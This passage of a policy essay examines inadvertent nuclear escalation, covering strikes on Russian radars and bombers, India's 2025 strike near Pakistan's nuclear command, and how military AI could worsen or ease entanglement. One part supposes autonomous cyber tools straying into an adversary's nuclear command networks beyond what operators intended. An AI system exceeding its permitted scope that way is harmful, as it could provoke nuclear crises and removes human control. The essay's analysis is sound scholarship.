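Acton (2024) wrote in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* that Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars had probably not weakened Russia's warning system much, because it had some redundancy. He was more worried about what Moscow might expect next, since Ukraine had shown that it considered such radars legitimate targets. He thought Russia was unlikely to respond with nuclear weapons, because that would be disproportionate, and saw more danger in new nuclear threats or a higher alert level. Moscow's mild reaction fits that assessment, but it also fits the view that such attacks create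 little pressure to escalate.

### The attack on Russia's bombers, 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* describes how Ukrainian agents smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from trucks near four air bases. The bombers there could carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Kyiv had an obvious conventional reason to destroy them.

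Estimates of the damage differ widely:

| Source of the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government | 41 | at least 13 |
| Senior NATO official | 40 | 10 to 13 |
| US officials | up to 20 | about 10 |

The American figures come from Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025), and the NATO figures from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025). The estimates are much closer on aircraft destroyed than on aircraft hit.

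Even by the higher estimates, the attack left Russia's second-strike force largely intact. Early satellite images and videos suggested that the drones had destroyed or damaged at least eight Tu-95s, out of about 65 strategic nuclear bombers. Bombers carry 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads. If those warheads were spread evenly among the aircraft, the strikes would have affected the delivery of about 2.5 per cent of the strategic arsenal. President Zelensky claimed that the attack had damaged or destroyed 34 per cent of the missile-carrying bombers, which would raise the share to about 7 per cent.

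Russian nuclear doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response among the conditions for nuclear use, and CSIS judged that the strikes met that condition. Yet CSIS found no public indication in the days that followed that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. The Kremlin had also said little in 2023, when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones. It reacted more strongly in November 2024, firing a dual-capable ballistic missile into Ukraine after Ukraine had struck conventional targets in Russia with Western missiles.

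Russia has therefore responded more to signs of Western involvement than to damage to its nuclear forces. Acton's account of misinterpreted warning helps explain why. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a Ukrainian attack could prepare the way for a nuclear strike only if the United States were behind it. In a war with NATO, Russia could have seen the same drone attacks as preparation for a nuclear strike.

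### Nur Khan air base, 2025

The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a closer parallel in that both countries have nuclear weapons. Before dawn on 10 May, India fired missiles at three major Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, is just over a mile from the military-run body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Reuters' *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink* reports that at least two missiles and several drones struck the base, destroying two roofs and hitting the hangar of a refuelling aircraft. A senior Indian officer said India had hit an operations command centre. Some of the missiles fired that day were BrahMos missiles, which Pakistan believes can carry a nuclear warhead but India says are conventional.

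Pakistan struck back at Indian air bases within hours. Its officials then told journalists that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear arsenal. Two and a half hours later, the defence minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. According to the Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, the prime minister called the meeting but then cancelled it. The paper finds no notable nuclear signalling during the crisis. One analyst told Reuters that the announcement might have been an indirect request for outside mediation. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, soon mediated in a round of telephone calls.

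Accounts differ on how Pakistan's leaders read the strike. The Express Tribune's *Indian attack on Nur Khan base prompted US intervention* cites a *New York Times* report in which a former American official said Pakistan had long feared a strike that would "decapitate" its nuclear command. The attack on Nur Khan reportedly looked like a possible signal that India intended this. But Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that there had been no nuclear concern. Dar had reason to play down the danger, while Washington had reason to stress it because it claimed credit for the ceasefire.

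Scholars of the region tend to emphasise restraint. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) judges that overt nuclear signalling was lower than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood, in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), thinks both leaderships have contained escalation rather well. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes the outcome to "mutual confidence" that neither side will force the other into a humiliating defeat or nuclear escalation. These explanations are compatible with entanglement theory, since leaders who fear that a strike near a nuclear headquarters could be misread have a reason to stop. But they also point to factors the theory largely leaves out, including mediators and the habits that two old enemies develop over repeated crises.

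### What Russian and Chinese experts expect

In 2017, Arbatov and two other Russian authors predicted that air and missile strikes on early-warning radars, bomber bases and similar sites would most likely cause rapid escalation to nuclear war. Ukraine has since hit both radars and bomber bases without that result. These attacks only partly test the prediction, because it concerned a war between Russia and NATO, in which there would be many more strikes and they would come from a side with nuclear weapons of its own.

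They also found that Russian fears far exceeded the technical threat. Rogozin, then deputy prime minister, had said that precise conventional weapons could destroy 90 per cent of Russia's strategic forces within hours. They cite Russian calculations that an attacker would need 14 cruise missiles to be 95 per cent certain of destroying one missile silo if the missiles typically missed by 5 metres, and 35 if they typically missed by 8 metres. At the higher figure, a single field of about 90 silos would take 3,150 missiles, and the United States did not have enough for all the fields. If Russia's leaders believed Rogozin's figure anyway, crisis instability could arise long before their arsenal was in real danger.

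According to the same authors, Russian strategists mostly ignored the possibility of unintended escalation because they assumed that any decision to use force would be rational. Yet some of them wrote about a limited nuclear strike during a conventional air campaign, meant "not to embitter, but to sober the aggressor." Such a strike would still be inadvertent escalation in Posen's sense if NATO had not intended its campaign to threaten Russia's nuclear forces.

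The argument over China has been mostly theoretical. In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that Chinese leaders could reasonably come to believe that an American conventional campaign was aimed at their nuclear arsenal, and might then see limited nuclear use as their "least bad option". Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel reported in 2019 that Chinese experts were confident that nuclear escalation was unlikely.

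In the 2017 volume, the Chinese scholars Tong Zhao and Li Bin describe a similar confidence, writing that most if not all Chinese experts have complete faith in China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China also had little direct experience of the nuclear crises that taught Washington and Moscow about inadvertent escalation, and some Chinese experts suspect that Americans stress the danger to discredit China's military modernisation. Zhao and Li themselves consider the risks real and growing, though somewhat less serious than many foreigners believe.

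This confidence could make a Chinese leader more reluctant to use nuclear weapons but more willing to attack American C3I. China's missiles would have a better chance of reaching regional targets if the United States lost the satellites that detect their launch, and some Chinese experts have argued for considering attacks on those satellites even in a conventional war. Acton's theory centres on this kind of attack, and an expert who believes nuclear escalation is very unlikely has less reason to advise against it.

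The more China mixes its nuclear and conventional forces, the more likely American strikes on its conventional missiles are to destroy nuclear ones too. China's land-based missiles are less mixed than outsiders sometimes fear, although current trends may change this. The mixing seems to be largely a by-product of organisational habits. Zhao and Li agree that China did not mix its forces to protect the conventional ones, but say it has since noticed that mixing gives this protection and is reluctant to separate them.

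### The sceptics' case

Kroenig and Massa think that Talmadge, Posen and Acton have never explained why a leader would choose to launch a nuclear weapon. A government whose nuclear forces are under attack can negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, send its submarines to sea or hide its mobile missiles. If it uses a nuclear weapon against a country that can retaliate, it invites the attack it fears. They argue that a limited strike would not solve this problem, because its power to coerce comes from the threat of more strikes, and a state that is losing its arsenal cannot make that threat convincingly.

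They apply this argument to China, which in 2021 kept its warheads under tight central control and lacked a robust early-warning system. Some of that has changed. Sood estimates that China has about 500 warheads and says it is moving towards quick-launch missiles and a strategy of responding on early warning. A larger arsenal should reduce the fear of losing it, but a country that plans to act on warning has more to fear from an attack on its radars and satellites.

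The argument about leaders' incentives is a persuasive answer to the idea that a threatened government must "use or lose" its weapons, but it is less damaging to Posen's wider claim. Kroenig and Massa's list of safer options includes nuclear alerts and veiled nuclear threats, which are steps in the sequence Posen feared. They also concede that alerts and delegating launch authority could plausibly lead to accidents. Their point about limited strikes applies least to Russia, which they agree can credibly threaten limited nuclear war because its force would survive.

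Their historical case draws on decades of experience with dual-capable weapons. American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons fought in Korea and flew reconnaissance missions over the Soviet Union, and Moscow did not respond with nuclear weapons. India used nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999. In 1991, the American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's command system, but Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

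These examples show that leaders do not treat every use of nuclear-capable aircraft as the start of a nuclear war. They are weaker evidence about attacks on nuclear forces and C3I, Posen and Acton's main concern, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that there had been no large war between nuclear powers, and no case in which dual-capable weapons could plausibly have disarmed an opponent.

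The four episodes described above fill part of this gap. None ended in nuclear use, which is some evidence for the sceptics, but four cases are too few to settle the matter. If each attack had carried a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all four without it would have been only about 6 per cent. At 10 per cent per attack, it would have been about 66 per cent, and at 1 per cent, about 96 per cent. The record therefore makes it hard to believe that such attacks usually lead to nuclear use, but it barely distinguishes a 1 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one. Acton made a similar point about the radar strikes, warning that an uneventful outcome should not obscure the danger, since even a small increase in the likelihood of nuclear war matters.

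The four attacks were also small. They support the theory's first claim, that conventional operations can reach nuclear weapons and C3I even when the attacker has other aims. But none came close to destroying a second-strike force or blinding a country's warning system, and none took place in a direct war between great powers. The pressure that Posen and Acton describe should grow with the share of the arsenal or warning system at risk, so mild responses to small losses are roughly what their theory predicts.

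Fear of escalation may have kept the attacks small. Kroenig and Massa suggest that states might leave dual-use systems alone because they think attacking them is too risky, and that entanglement could be stabilising for this reason. If they are right, nuclear weapons have gone unused partly because attackers were cautious, so their non-use is weaker evidence of how victims would respond to a larger attack.

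The evidence is weakest on how leaders and commanders interpreted events. Savitsky seems to have misread what was happening around him, and Pakistani leaders may have done so for a few hours. It is unknown whether anyone in the Kremlin took the damage at Armavir for the start of an American attack. The Soviet submarine commanders kept the story of B-59 quiet for almost forty years, and the Russian and Pakistani deliberations of 2024 and 2025 may stay secret for as long.

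## What does AI in military operations change?

In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), James Johnson, then a lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, thinks AI would probably strengthen all three of Posen's causes. AI can make conventional weapons better at finding and hitting targets, so weapons that one state buys for defence may look to another like a threat to its nuclear forces. It can worsen the fog of war by giving commanders more information than they can check and less time to check it. And armed forces that already prefer the offensive may grow more confident that they can hunt down hidden missiles.

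The argument so far is Posen's, applied to new equipment, but Johnson also defines inadvertent escalation more broadly. He says it occurs when one side crosses a threshold that it considers harmless and the other considers significant. Posen's definition requires a conventional military operation that puts pressure on an opponent's nuclear forces, whereas Johnson's also covers disinformation and angry rhetoric online. His examples include the threats that Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un exchanged in 2017, and the false images that fed Indian calls for retaliation against Pakistan after a terrorist attack in Kashmir in 2019. He also imagines an outsider spreading a false report during a crisis that one side's missiles have left their garrisons.

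The wider definition is useful because governments draw their red lines in different places. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses a similar one. But it groups together dangers that have little in common. A leader who reacts angrily to a forged video has not lost a radar or a submarine, and keeping bombers away from dual-use radars would not reduce that danger. Disinformation is relevant to Posen's mechanism mainly when it changes how leaders interpret a real military loss, for instance if a government that has just lost a warning satellite also sees convincing false reports of a missile launch. Claims about tracking, cyber operations, early warning and shared software depend more directly on Posen's or Acton's mechanisms.

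### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

If AI could detect mobile missiles and submarines in satellite images, radio intercepts and sonar recordings, conventional forces could destroy those weapons during an ordinary campaign, creating the pressure Posen described.

*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) reports that the US military has used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Tools such as Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, sifted satellite and signals data faster than people could and flagged possible targets for commanders. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war did not show whether such tools could find a nuclear power's hidden forces.

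Tracking an entire nuclear force is much harder and is still only a projection. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making arsenals easier to destroy. They assumed that satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes while drones and other aircraft watched from a distance. Horowitz and colleagues reply that in a real war the enemy would interfere with the sensors and hide its launchers. The attacker would also have to find every launcher and hit it before it moved or fired.

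They are just as doubtful about submarines. A hunter must detect a submarine, identify it, fix its position and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and water carries data slowly and over short distances. Relays on the surface or in the air would help, but an enemy can jam them. Much of this objection is based on physics, so progress in AI since 2019 has weakened it less than their doubts about whether software could coordinate so many vehicles.

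Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would have only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all 50. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, that chance would rise only to about 61 per cent, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will make a disarming first strike attractive.

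It is a weaker answer to Posen, whose argument depends only on continuing losses. An attacker that found half the launchers would not disarm its opponent, but the opponent would have only 25 left and a strong fear of losing them too. Faster tracking would also leave less time for diplomacy. In the earlier example of 20 submarines, the force lost one every two days, so its leaders reached their limit of 12 remaining on day 16. If better tracking doubled the rate of loss, they would reach it on day 8.

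Leaders may also act on an exaggerated idea of what AI can do. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a government that believes its deterrent is vulnerable, rightly or wrongly, may raise its alert level or delegate authority to launch. Johnson finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. If American leaders were confident enough in AI to rely on it to find mobile missiles, they would lose more if an enemy attacked the satellites that supplied the data, and they would have more reason to think that their damage-limitation window was closing.

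### Cyber tools that stray

A program that spreads through an enemy's networks and chooses its own route may reach machines its operators never meant to target. Horowitz and colleagues warn that autonomous cyber tools could "stumble into" sensitive parts of an adversary's strategic networks during a crisis or war. Autonomous weapons could cause a similar problem by hitting part of a regional command system that connects to the national one.

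An attack by an AI tool can cause accidental or inadvertent escalation. If the tool malfunctioned, the escalation is accidental, and better testing might have prevented it. If the tool worked as intended but the conventional network it attacked also carried nuclear orders, the escalation is inadvertent, and Acton calls the attack incidental. The victim would struggle to tell the two cases apart and might mistake either for preparation for a nuclear strike.

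Autonomy also complicates Acton's proposed rule on presidential approval, because a program that picks its path in fractions of a second cannot wait for approval at each step. The president would have to approve in advance which networks it may enter, and its designers would have to make sure it stayed within them.

People already use AI to look for weaknesses in military communications. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, mentions an Iran-linked actor who used Claude to track American naval forces and research vulnerabilities in ships' satellite terminals, until Anthropic disrupted the work. A person directed that research, and Schuler mentions no nuclear network.

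American and Chinese security experts want their governments to prepare for a still hypothetical case in which an autonomous AI tool inadvertently interferes with a nuclear command network. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), they warn that this could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

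### Early warning in China

An early-warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. To guard against false alarms, the US military requires two different sources, usually infrared satellites and radars, to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before retaliating. Specialists call this "dual phenomenology". China now has both kinds of sensor, and the Pentagon believes they are meant to let China retaliate before an enemy's first strike lands. But Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that China probably lacks the American safeguard.

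Chinese military researchers have concentrated on data fusion, which often uses machine learning to combine measurements from many sensors into one assessment. Fusion can reduce the effect of noise and speed up detection, and some Chinese analysts expect AI to help distinguish real attacks from false ones. But officers may no longer be able to see which sensor detected what. Suppose a satellite and a radar each have a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false alarm in a given period. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. Fusion would lose much of that protection if one strong false signal could determine the combined assessment.

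A false alarm from faulty software would be a cause of accidental escalation. Entanglement becomes relevant when a conventional war damages the sensors, and fusing their data could then help or harm. A system that fuses data from several sensors can keep working after it loses one, so Beijing might feel less blind after an American strike on a radar, which would ease crisis instability. But Chinese officers might also trust a high-confidence assessment without realising that it now relied on data from a single satellite.

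China's conventional air defences could become entangled with its nuclear warning system. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, includes the detection of cruise missiles and stealth aircraft in "strategic early warning", although Richter and Tom think China wants this mainly for air and missile defence. If China fed air-defence data into its nuclear warning system, an American campaign against its air defences would also degrade that system, much as NATO's air campaign would have done in Posen's first case.

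China's radars and satellites are in service, but the evidence that AI combines their data comes mostly from research papers. Richter and Tom caution that outsiders cannot easily judge what confirmation China requires before nuclear use, but they think it unlikely that China has automated retaliation. In 2021, one expert warned against automated retaliation in the Chinese military's newspaper, citing the nuclear false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

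### Software that serves both kinds of command

A data centre or AI model that both conventional and nuclear commands relied on would be dual-use in the same sense as the satellites Acton discusses. Simple rule-based automation has been part of nuclear operations for decades, but in 2021 Johnson believed that no state had yet integrated modern AI into its nuclear targeting, command or launch systems.

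CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes an internal Pentagon memo hinting that the military was using Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had called for the company's technology to be out of military operations within six months. Anthropic's Claude also flagged targets in Iran, so one company's software may have served conventional and nuclear work at the same time. But "nuclear weapons" could cover anything from maintenance records to early warning.

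The danger depends on what the conventional and nuclear commands share. If they run copies of the same model on separate computers, an enemy that destroys one set leaves the other running, though both copies may contain the same flaw. If they share a data centre, a missile or cyberattack could disable both functions at once, as with a dual-use satellite. A shared system would also attract spies. An enemy that broke in to read conventional target lists would also have entered a nuclear system, so Acton's argument that espionage can look like an attack would apply.

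American policy encourages wide use of the same commercial models. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a promise in a Pentagon memo to give three million personnel leading American models "at all classification levels". Different parts of the government still use different tools and safety standards. This variety makes errors harder to catch, but also makes one attack less likely to disable everything.

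### The Chinese ship and the simulated crises

CNN reported in September 2026 that an error involving AI had brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme to or through the Middle East had circulated across the US military.

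According to Schuler's summary of the CNN investigation, an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, reliable work. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

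CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was really carrying. One of the sources said that the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also attributes the discovery to officials, while The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst.

This was an intelligence error that risked a clash between two nuclear powers. If fighting had followed, it would have been closer to accidental escalation than to inadvertent escalation in Posen's sense, because it would have resulted from an error. No account reports a threat to either country's nuclear forces or C3I. The incident supports a narrower point about the fog of war, that AI can make a false claim look well established before anyone has checked it. The same kind of error would bear directly on entanglement if, for example, a nuclear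 missile unit was reported as conventional and put on a target list. Commanders might also have less time to find the mistake than they had with a merchant ship.

Simulations in which language models play national leaders relate less directly to the theory. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, set models against one another in nuclear crises and recorded how far they chose to escalate, so it mainly measures deliberate escalation. To test entanglement, a simulation would have to include a conventional attack that damages a dual-use radar or satellite, then examine how the victim interprets the loss.

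### How AI could reduce the danger

AI might also make several of these situations safer. Horowitz and colleagues point out that modern sensors produce more data than people can read. Software that processed it quickly could show leaders that no surprise attack was under way when they might otherwise assume one was. Johnson thinks this could be especially valuable to countries without the advanced warning networks of the United States and Russia. Better warning might help China tell a nuclear attack from a conventional one, except where the missiles can carry either type of warhead. AI could also find weaknesses in command networks before an enemy does.

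AI could also help planners. Johnson suggests using it to design and run war games that test different scenarios, which fits Acton's aim of making officers aware of the problem. Software could also check every proposed target against a list of dual-use assets and warn a planner that, for example, an air-defence radar also watches for nuclear missiles. Its warnings would depend on the quality of the intelligence behind the list, and governments often conceal what their systems do. Still, it would address Posen's worry that military organisations habitually plan operations without considering the nuclear implications.

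Horowitz and colleagues also think AI could reduce some countries' reliance on nuclear weapons. Much of the technology comes from the commercial sector and spreads more easily than stealth aircraft or jet engines. A weaker state that could defend itself with cheap autonomous weapons would have less need to threaten nuclear use. But if the stronger side gained most from AI, the weaker side might rely on nuclear weapons more. These shifts would mainly affect deliberate escalation, and would bear on Posen's argument only indirectly, by changing how badly each side needed the operations that risk inadvertent escalation.

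These benefits depend on how armed forces use the technology. A fast warning system helps only if leaders use the extra time to think, and that time may disappear if both sides use AI to speed up their attacks. Horowitz and colleagues do not say whether automation will make nuclear war more or less likely overall, but they consider the potential risks large.

### Human control and restraint in targeting

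In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle guards against automated launch, but it does not restrict the conventional attacks that cause entanglement. In every scenario that Posen and Acton describe, a human could retain control and still decide to use nuclear weapons after a conventional campaign had made their use look necessary.

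Some proposals do address targeting. Johnson suggested in 2021 that nuclear powers ban attacks on one another's nuclear command systems and write the ban into international law. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, the American and Chinese experts who warned about AI and command networks want to treat nuclear systems as a red line, require human control over consequential cyberattacks and set up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) presents the idea as building on the 2024 principle.

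Dual-use assets would make any red line hard to draw. Two governments might readily agree not to attack a network that carried only nuclear orders, but they would find it much harder to agree to spare the dual-use satellites in Acton's main example. Dual-use assets also limit what human control of cyberattacks can achieve, because a commander can approve an attack on a network used by conventional forces without knowing that nuclear forces use it too.

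The proposal for a hotline has made the most progress. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. A working channel could help with misinterpreted warning, because a government could explain that a cyber tool had strayed or that a strike had a conventional purpose. The other side would still have to believe the explanation, and a message would not restore a lost satellite or ease the pressure to act before a damage-limitation window closes.

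The red line and the rule on cyberattacks are still proposals. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements on either subject, at a time when traditional arms control is failing. In November 2026, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, announced a project to identify measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.
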